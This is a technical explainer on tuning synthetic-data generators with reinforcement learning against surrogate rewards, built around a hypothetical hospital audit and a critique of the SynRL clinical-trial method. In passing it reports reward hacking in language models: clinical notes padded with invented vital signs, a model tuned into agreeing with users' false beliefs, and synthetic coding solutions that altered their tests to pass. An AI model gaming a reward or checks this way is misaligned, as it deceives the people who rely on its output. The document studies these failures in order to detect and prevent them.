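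Including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small fraction of the training problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of problems had known answers and declined only slightly with 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. This result may depend on the evaluator being the model in training, so a frozen evaluator might need more known answers.

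For a data generator, the closest equivalent would be to compute a small share of the rewards by training the users' own learner on synthetic data and testing it on real records. The same percentages may not work, because this test gives one score for a whole dataset and is much noisier than a known answer.

### Redundant records and lost variety

A data generator can also separate the surrogate from the goal in ways that a chatbot cannot, such as by producing redundant records. Rewarding records individually can encourage this, as the nearest-neighbour Shapley value does when it overvalues copies. One sign of redundancy is that record scores rise while the score of the whole dataset stays flat. Another check is to train the learner on a random fifth of the records. If it does as well as it does with all of them, and this wasn't true for the reference generator, the other records add nothing.

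Variety can shrink even if no two records are alike, as when most of PROPEL's coding tasks came to involve sorting. The KL penalty should prevent this but may not. With penalty weight β, the best possible generator is

π(x) proportional to π_ref(x) · exp( r(x)/β )

Suppose two kinds of patient are equally useful, but an error in the surrogate gives one of them a reward 0.05 higher. Optimisation then multiplies the ratio of the favoured kind to the other by 1.6 at β = 0.1, and by 148 at β = 0.01.

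GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this concentration follows from the objective, not from a poor training algorithm. With a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct outputs, the ideal solution tends to put most of its probability on a few kinds of output. Equal rewards have this effect because they preserve the reference generator's proportions among the rewarded outputs, so if one type of useful patient was 100 times as common as another, it stays 100 times as common.

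*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents collapse, because it proves that the KL-penalised optimum gives every output a probability above zero if the reference does. Both results can be true. A type of patient with a probability of one in a million has a probability above zero, but a dataset of 5,000 patients will almost certainly not contain one.

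Training dynamics add to the problem. The basic policy gradient, without a penalty, changes an output's logit (its score inside the model) in proportion to the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If two equally good types of output have shares of 60% and 30%, the first type's logit therefore rises twice as fast, and its lead grows. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model of this kind, in which the correct output that starts ahead eventually takes all the probability, even though every correct output earns the same reward.

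*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further risk of pass-or-fail rewards. The ideal generator would keep the reference's mix of valid records and drop the invalid ones, but a real network may not be able to represent that mix. If the KL penalty is also weak, training tends to narrow the generator to fewer and fewer distinct valid outputs.

Two proposed remedies change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale rewards so that the ideal solution covers all the high-reward regions, and report more variety and better performance in language models and molecule-generating models. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, which lowers the relative reward for common outcomes. In a data generator, this would also magnify any error in the score of a rare record, so a trainer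 who uses it should probably clip the adjusted reward.

The largest topic's share of the generated data and the Vendi score show lost variety directly, but the loss may also appear in the learner's results. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning often raises a language model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. If a learner trained on synthetic problems shows the same pattern, the problems may teach too few methods.

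### Reusing one test set and one learner

Every reward computed on the hospital's 1,000 reward patients gives the generator some information about those particular people. Suppose 100 versions of the generator are equally good, and their measured AUCs differ only through random error with a standard deviation of 0.005. The one with the highest measured AUC will, on average, look 0.013 better than it is. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the surrogate is the score on a finite sample. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root of K in their formula to earlier research on the same bias in repeated data analysis.

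The generator is overfitting to the patients used for the reward if the score keeps rising on them but not on other real patients. This comparison only works if the other patients were never used in the reward. *Optimsyn*'s result on MedQA doesn't meet that condition, because the test questions were part of the reward. The KL penalty limits how far the generator can adapt to the sample but doesn't remove the bias. Using more reward patients helps, as does drawing a different random subset of them for each update, though over a long run the generator will eventually adapt to the whole group.

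A generator can adapt to the learner used for the reward as well as to a sample. Thrush and colleagues' QR code is an extreme case, because the pattern depended on GPT-2's particular starting weights. When a generator adapts this way, the learner used for the reward improves while other learners don't. If the hospital rewards the AUC of a logistic regression, it should therefore track the boosted trees too. Averaging several learners in the reward is a sensible remedy, but as with any ensemble, it helps less when the learners are similar, because four versions of logistic regression share most of their weaknesses. Adaptation to one learner isn't inevitable, as the generator in *Montessori-Instruct* also helped other students.

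When the learner changes during training, rewards from different rounds stop being comparable. Under R-Zero's difficulty reward, a problem gets a lower reward once the learner usually solves it, so the reward can fall while training is going well. It can also rise because the learner has got worse and problems it had mastered count as suitably hard again.

To detect this, the trainer can keep a fixed batch of old records and score it again with each new version of the learner. Any change in the scores then comes from the learner. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a frozen evaluator and one that changed with the model, but their evaluator only judged answers. Changes in the learner are likely to matter more when the reward depends on what data would improve it. Recomputing scores each round, as Li and colleagues do with influence, keeps the reward up to date. To see whether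 the generator has improved, the trainer should train a fresh learner from the same starting point each time.

### Uses that the reward leaves out

A generator tuned for one use is not rewarded for preserving anything else. In an experiment from *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a second model scored the notes for completeness. The rubric gave credit for recorded vital signs, so the scoring model overrated notes with plausible values that nobody had mentioned. A researcher who later used such notes to study blood pressure would be analysing invented numbers.

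To detect this kind of neglect, the trainer needs to track some measures outside the reward throughout tuning. For the heart failure data, these could be the 66 correlations that don't involve readmission, or the predicted risk for kidney patients. They should stay out of the reward because the generator can learn to satisfy any measure in it.

A fidelity term protects some uses of the data that the reward doesn't measure directly, by rewarding resemblance to real data. It differs from a KL penalty when the reference generator is wrong. Suppose severe kidney disease affects 6% of real patients but only 1% of the reference generator's. Correcting this makes such records six times as common, and the KL penalty subtracts 1.8β from the reward for each one, while a good fidelity term would reward the correction. But a fidelity term protects only the properties it measures, and the column similarity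 used to tune CTGAN did not detect the loss of the therapy's effect. Requiring a minimum level of fidelity, as the hospital's specification does, is safer than making fidelity one term in a sum.

Validity checks have a similar limit because they are themselves surrogates. The checks in *Optimsyn* cover format, non-triviality and safety, and they stop obviously bad data. But bad data can still pass a check. *Countdown-Code* (2026) kept 15,599 synthetic solutions to a coding puzzle that had passed an automatic test, and about 1.2% of them used cheats such as altering the test.

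### Retraining the surrogate

Instead of restraining the generator, a trainer can repair the surrogate with new true measurements. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of doing this repeatedly. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new surrogate for each stage, their reinforcement learning curve becomes

R = d · ( α − β · log d + β · log k )

With a single surrogate, the true score peaks at distance d, where it equals βd. Four stages would raise the score at that distance to 2.4βd, though this estimate is probably optimistic. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances covered in each stage add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages get too short.

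The new measurements also have to include the surrogate's mistakes. Only 1.6% of the untuned model's clinical notes contained three or more invented vital signs. Eight random notes would include one of these about 12% of the time. If tuning raises the share to 20%, eight notes from the tuned model include at least one 83% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore choose the notes to label in a different way:

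1. Tune a copy of the generator against the current surrogate, so that the copy exploits its errors.
2. Draw notes from this copy, and keep a less probable note more often than a highly probable one.
3. Obtain true scores for the selected notes and use them to correct the surrogate.
4. Return to the original generator and tune it against the corrected surrogate.

They call the distribution of the selected notes the envelope. Assuming the true reward and the corrected surrogate are both close to the current surrogate, the envelope minimises the worst-case value of one factor in their upper bound on the loss from tuning.

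The researchers compared this with labelling ordinary notes, using only eight labelled notes each time. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true scores in place of physicians, and another model rewrote the surrogate's rubric. The table shows averages over three seeds after 128 DPO updates.

| Notes labelled | Three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, for comparison | 1.6% | 0.651 |
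| Ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Notes from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Retraining on ordinary notes left most of the problem in place. Envelope notes prevented it, but quality rose by only 0.007 over the untuned model.

A second experiment shows how little ordinary labels can help. A model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the surrogate rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before tuning and 37.7% after it. Correcting the surrogate with 256 ordinary labels left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%.

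For a data generator, this approach suits goals that people can judge one record at a time, such as whether a note is faithful to its transcript. When the goal is a learner's performance, each label requires a training run on a whole dataset. Dandapanthula and colleagues didn't test that case, but the hospital could follow the same principle by taking its true measurements on datasets from generators already tuned against the surrogate.

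### Stopping on true measurements

The most direct safeguard is to measure the goal during tuning and stop when it falls. Unlike a KL limit, this doesn't require the trainer to know in advance how far the surrogate can be trusted. A reasonable rule is to stop once the AUC is two standard errors (about 0.008 in the pilot) below its best value so far, and go back to the best checkpoint. In the pilot, the AUC fell from 0.717 at update 100 to 0.706 at update 200, so the hospital would stop there and release the generator from update 100.

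If the hospital measured only at updates 0 and 400, it would see a fall of 0.020 and conclude that tuning had failed, when a shorter run would have helped. Frequent measurements use compute and privacy budget, so it makes sense to concentrate them around the point where the pilots peaked. The KL penalty is still useful because it slows changes to the generator, which limits the damage that can occur between measurements.

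Rentschler and Roberts point out that early stopping avoids the collapse but leaves the evaluator's weakness in place. To go further, a trainer has to improve the surrogate or include true measurements in the reward. Early stopping also prevents only the failures that the trainer measures, so a stopping rule based on AUC would not have detected the invented vital signs.

Choosing when to stop is also a form of selection. If the hospital compares many checkpoints on the 500 patients reserved for that purpose, the chosen checkpoint's AUC on those patients will be slightly too high, for the same reason as with the reward patients. The hospital can use that AUC to choose a checkpoint, but it needs the 1,500 patients in the unopened audit set to estimate how good the chosen generator is.

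## Judging a finished generator: the SynRL case

The hospital can open its audit set only once, so it has to decide beforehand what to test. SynRL, the method Das and colleagues used to tune generators of clinical trial records, is a useful case to practise on because it combines a surrogate utility, a fidelity term and a reference penalty, and has published results on real patients.

### The reward and the penalty

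SynRL starts with a generator that has already learned to imitate the trial records. In most of the experiments this is TVAE, a variational autoencoder, which compresses a record into a short code and builds a new record from the code. During tuning, the generator takes a real record x, produces a synthetic record x̂ from it and receives the reward

r = s − | x − x̂ |₁

Here s is the synthetic record's nearest-neighbour Shapley value, which is its share of the credit when a nearest-neighbour model trained on the synthetic records predicts a chosen column of the real ones. The other term is the sum of the absolute differences between the two records in each column. Das and colleagues avoided Euclidean distance because it gives too much weight to continuous columns and too little to yes-or-no columns, which are common in trial data.

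PPO then updates the generator to raise the average of this reward minus the usual KL penalty. The penalty's weight is apparently 1, since the paper's formula has no β. When the tuned generator produces data for users, the records are also ranked by this reward so that users get the highest-ranked ones.

The distance term is meant to preserve fidelity, but it also rewards copying, because it takes its best value when a synthetic record exactly matches a real patient's. This makes the privacy tests especially important.

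The utility term may also be too small to matter. If the nearest-neighbour model's score is its accuracy, the Shapley values of all the records add up to at most 1. For a dataset of 4,683 patients, the average value is then at most about 0.0002, while getting a single yes-or-no column wrong adds a penalty of 1, unless the software rescales the terms. For a numerical target, the values presumably depend on squared errors and could be much larger. A run without s would show how much the surrogate contributes, but the researchers report none.

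### Four datasets and their targets

| Dataset | Patients after cleaning | Target to predict | Tuning epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma trial | 310 | Respiratory rate at the last visit | 200 |
| Breast cancer trial | 969 | One adverse event | 2 |
| Lung cancer trial | 527 | Best response to treatment, in two classes | 10 |
| 27 trials of CAR-T, an immune-cell therapy for cancer | 4,683 | Death | 50 |

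The full title of the SynRL paper refers to "human-preferred clinical endpoints", and the preference is the choice of which column to predict. Nobody compares or rates records the way people compare or rate a chatbot's answers to train it. For melanoma, the chosen column is a routine vital sign, although a researcher studying the trial would probably care more about survival or tumour growth.

Das and colleagues measured usefulness by training a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on each generator's data and testing it on real patients. This is a sensible choice because the reward uses a nearest-neighbour model, and a generator that had merely adapted to that model would not necessarily do well with a forest. However, the reward and the test used the same target column.

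### The results

| Training data | Melanoma, squared error | Breast cancer, AUROC | Lung cancer, AUROC | CAR-T, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 4.47 ± 0.73 | 0.87 ± 0.18 | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.65 ± 0.06 |
| TVAE, untuned | 6.25 ± 1.18 | 0.89 ± 0.16 | 0.54 ± 0.07 | 0.65 ± 0.05 |
| TVAE tuned with SynRL | 4.99 ± 0.70 | 0.91 ± 0.15 | 0.58 ± 0.09 | 0.67 ± 0.06 |
| CTGAN, untuned | 5.42 ± 0.61 | 0.85 ± 0.17 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
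| CopulaGAN, untuned | 6.28 ± 1.24 | 0.85 ± 0.18 | 0.38 ± 0.08 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |

The AUC in the hospital's specification is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the CAR-T data, it is the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the model tends to rank patients backwards. For melanoma, the measure is the average squared error, so lower is better.

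Das and colleagues have a reasonable case. SynRL improved on its base generator in all four tasks and closed 71% of the gap to real data for melanoma. Tuning CTGAN the same way also reduced its melanoma error. Fidelity hardly changed, with column similarity moving by at most 0.003 and column-pair similarity by at most 0.009.

The researchers also tried the more obvious approach of adding a prediction loss to TVAE's ordinary training on the melanoma data. The squared error was between 44 and 64, and the similarity of column pairs fell from 0.936 to below 0.58. Although they had tuned the size of the added network to make the comparison fair, even the smallest weight tested on the prediction loss made predictions ten times worse than using no prediction loss. The set-up may have been at fault, so the comparison doesn't show that direct training can't work.

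### How large the gains are

The ± figures are presumably standard deviations over the ten groups of test patients. If so, and if the groups count as independent, the melanoma gain is 2.9 standard errors. The gains for lung cancer, CAR-T and breast cancer are 1.1, 0.8 and 0.3 standard errors, so each could easily be noise. Comparing the two generators within each test group might give a clearer answer, but this can't be done from the published averages. All four results are gains, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if each were a coin toss.

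These spreads also leave out the variation between training runs, which Decruyenaere and colleagues found to be large for CTGAN. Repeating SynRL's tuning would be easy, since ten epochs on the melanoma data took two to three minutes on one older graphics card. At that speed, ten full runs of 200 epochs would take seven to ten hours.

The melanoma result needs two more comparisons. Switching from TVAE to untuned CTGAN achieves two thirds of the improvement. There is also no figure for a model that predicts the average respiratory rate for every patient. Its squared error would equal the variance of the rate, so if patients' rates had a standard deviation of 2.2 breaths per minute, its error would be 4.84, lower than SynRL's.

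The tuned generator's lung cancer data are of little use for the chosen task. They give an AUROC of 0.58, which is close to guessing, and tuning closed only 12% of the gap to real data. Reversing the ranking from CopulaGAN's data would give a higher AUROC, 0.62.

### Whether the test patients were new

The accuracy tests used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the real patients into ten groups and tests on each in turn. The forest trained on real data learned only from the other nine groups, while the forest trained on synthetic data learned from all of it. The generator that produced the synthetic data may have learned from the patients in the test group.

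Das and colleagues describe training the generator on 80% of patients and holding out the other 20%, but only for the privacy tests. They compute the reward on a fixed set of real patients, which they also call the test set. They don't say whether this set overlaps with the ten test groups, or whether they trained a new generator for each group. These details come from the November 2024 version of the paper. They revised it in February 2025, but the abstract and the listed file size stayed the same, so the revision probably changed little. Their published code may show what they did.

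If the researchers used one generator for all ten groups, it must have learned from some of the test patients, because the groups together contain every patient. Untuned TVAE would have had the same advantage, but only SynRL could also have gained from rewards computed on the test patients, which would make the comparison between the two unfair. Neither problem arises if the researchers trained and tuned a separate generator for each group without using that group's test patients.

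Synthetic data from SynRL gave better predictions than real data for breast cancer and CAR-T. Reuse of test patients could explain this, and so could noise, since both differences are smaller than the spreads. The improvement could also be real, because synthetic data can smooth out accidents in a small sample. The reward can't fully explain the result, because untuned TVAE also beat real data for breast cancer and matched it for CAR-T.

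The researchers stopped tuning when the loss no longer seemed to fall, which avoided picking the stopping point by its test score. But the loss contains only the reward and the penalty, so it can't reveal drift. Without accuracy measurements during tuning, nobody can tell whether the melanoma generator was still improving at epoch 200 or had been better at epoch 50.

### Uses and patients that the tests left out

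Researchers often study trial records to compare treatments. The breast cancer data contain only patients from the control group, and all the CAR-T patients received the treatment, so neither dataset can show whether tuning preserves a treatment effect.

Before training the generator on the CAR-T data, Das and colleagues also removed every adverse event that affected less than 5% of patients. This is a common way to simplify a table, but it means the results don't show how well the generator reproduces rare events.

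Staying close to the base generator's fidelity is also a modest standard. In the breast cancer and CAR-T data, about nine in ten synthetic columns differed detectably from the real ones, both before and after tuning. With thousands of patients, a statistical test will detect even harmless differences, but in the breast cancer data the same test flagged only 34% of CTGAN's columns. In the melanoma data, the middle half of the synthetic heart rates covered a narrower range than in the real data, so a researcher using these records would underestimate the variation between patients.

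### The rise in melanoma inference risk

The average inference risk fell after tuning in three datasets, but rose from 0.099 to 0.145 for melanoma. Das and colleagues measured it with Anonymeter, a tool from *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022). The simulated attacker knows some facts about a real patient, finds the most similar synthetic record and copies its value for a secret column. The tool runs the same attack on control patients whom the generator never saw, and calculates

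R = ( success on training patients − success on control patients ) / ( 1 − success on control patients )

Subtracting the control rate separates what the data reveal about particular people from general medical patterns. If the attacker guesses correctly for 60% of control patients, a risk of 0.099 means guessing correctly for about 64% of training patients, and a risk of 0.145 means about 66%.

A difference this small is hard to measure with only 310 patients. Holding out 20% of them leaves 62 controls, so a success rate near 60% has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Averaging over many columns helps, but every column relies on the same 62 people. *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* assumes at least a few thousand controls. The tool provides confidence intervals, but the SynRL results don't include them.

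Das and colleagues note that a few unusual columns could influence the average. The published percentages of dissimilar columns imply that the melanoma table has 57 columns, so an average rise of 0.046 means a total rise of about 2.6 (0.046 × 57). If risks range from 0 to 1, at least three columns must have become riskier. The results for each column would show which ones did and whether they matter.

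The melanoma generator had the longest tuning and the fewest patients. Longer tuning with a reward for closeness to real records could have led to copying, but the risk fell in the other three datasets, so tuning doesn't always raise it. With one run per dataset, chance could also explain the result.

### An audit for the hospital

The hospital can turn the same questions into a procedure for judging its heart failure generator. It should save the generator, the analysis code and the pass marks before it opens the audit set.

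1. **Build fair controls.** Give the untuned generator the same extra computing time, spent on ordinary training, and the same number of attempts at choosing its settings. If the reward also filters the tuned generator's records, apply the filter to the untuned generator's records as well. Tune another copy with the penalties but without the surrogate, to see whether the surrogate is responsible for any gain.
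2. **Test on fresh patients.** Draw ten datasets from each generator, repeat the tuning with several random seeds, and train the users' logistic regression on each dataset. Test every model on the 1,500 audit patients.
3. **Change the learner.** Repeat the test with boosted trees, and with one kind of model that played no part in any earlier decision.
4. **Run an analysis that the reward ignored.** The hospital could estimate the effect of a heart drug on length of stay and compare the answer with the real files.
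5. **Check rare groups.** Compare predicted and observed readmission rates for patients with severe kidney disease.
6. **Attack the data.** Test whether an attacker learns more about patients who influenced the generator than about the audit patients.

The audit set limits the precision of the answers. With 1,500 patients, of whom a quarter return, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.016. The models trained on synthetic and on real records are tested on the same patients, so much of the error cancels in the difference between their AUCs. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.007. The hospital can then be 95% confident that the true shortfall is within the permitted 0.03 if the measured shortfall is below about 0.018.

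The kidney check is much weaker because its margin of error is about 9 points. It can detect a large failure, but passing it provides little reassurance.

For the privacy tests, the hospital can draw on *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025), for which 13 experts rated recommendations over three rounds. The panel agreed that similarity between synthetic and real records is not a suitable measure of privacy on its own. It also agreed that a differential privacy budget is informative only when ε is close to 0, so the hospital should run the attacks even though its generator satisfies ε ≤ 2.

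The panel wants results for single datasets and across several. The average describes the generator, but the hospital releases one file, and that file determines the patients' exposure, so the hospital should test attacks on it too. The hospital should also vary what the attacker knows. In a simulation by Pilgram and colleagues on ten health datasets, attacks that tried to match all 20 columns were far less successful than the best attacks on fewer columns, because a synthetic record rarely matches a real one in every column.

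The 1,000 patients used to compute rewards also influenced the generator, so the hospital can't use them as controls and should run the attack on them as a separate group.

Membership attacks try to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. All the audit patients have heart failure, so a test on them shows only whether an attacker can tell which heart failure patients' records the hospital used. Measuring how well someone could discover that a neighbour has heart failure would require controls from the general population.

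### What should block release

A privacy failure should block release whatever the accuracy, because the hospital can't recall records once outsiders have copied them. The panel considers the risk of inferring a secret attribute unacceptable only if the attacker does much better on training patients than on controls and is also accurate in absolute terms. In an example by Pilgram and colleagues, one attacker has an AUROC of 0.4 on training patients and 0.1 on controls, while another has 0.9 and 0.6. Both gaps are 0.3, but only the second attacker has learned the diagnosis. The hospital must choose the limits itself. The panel was uncertain even about a suggested starting value of 0.2 for one membership score.

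| Audit result | Decision |
|---|---|
| An attack exceeds both privacy limits | Block release |
| The privacy result is too imprecise to rule this out | Hold the data until a larger control group is available |
| The AUC shortfall exceeds 0.03, or the kidney floor fails | Block release |
| The logistic regression passes but other learners fail | Release only for logistic regression, with a warning |
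| The data show a drug effect that is absent from the real files | Block release, since the specification lists this as a harm |
| The tuned generator passes but does no better than the controls | Release data from the simplest control that passes |

Under these rules, SynRL's lung cancer data could not be used to predict treatment response, because their AUROC is 0.30 below that of real records. The melanoma data would need a more precise privacy test before use. The breast cancer and CAR-T data meet the accuracy condition on the published averages, but they would still need their own privacy tests and confirmation on patients not used by the generator or the reward.

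If the hospital's generator fails the audit, retuning it in response makes the 1,500 patients' records part of the working data. The next version would need a new audit set, perhaps of patients admitted since the first audit.
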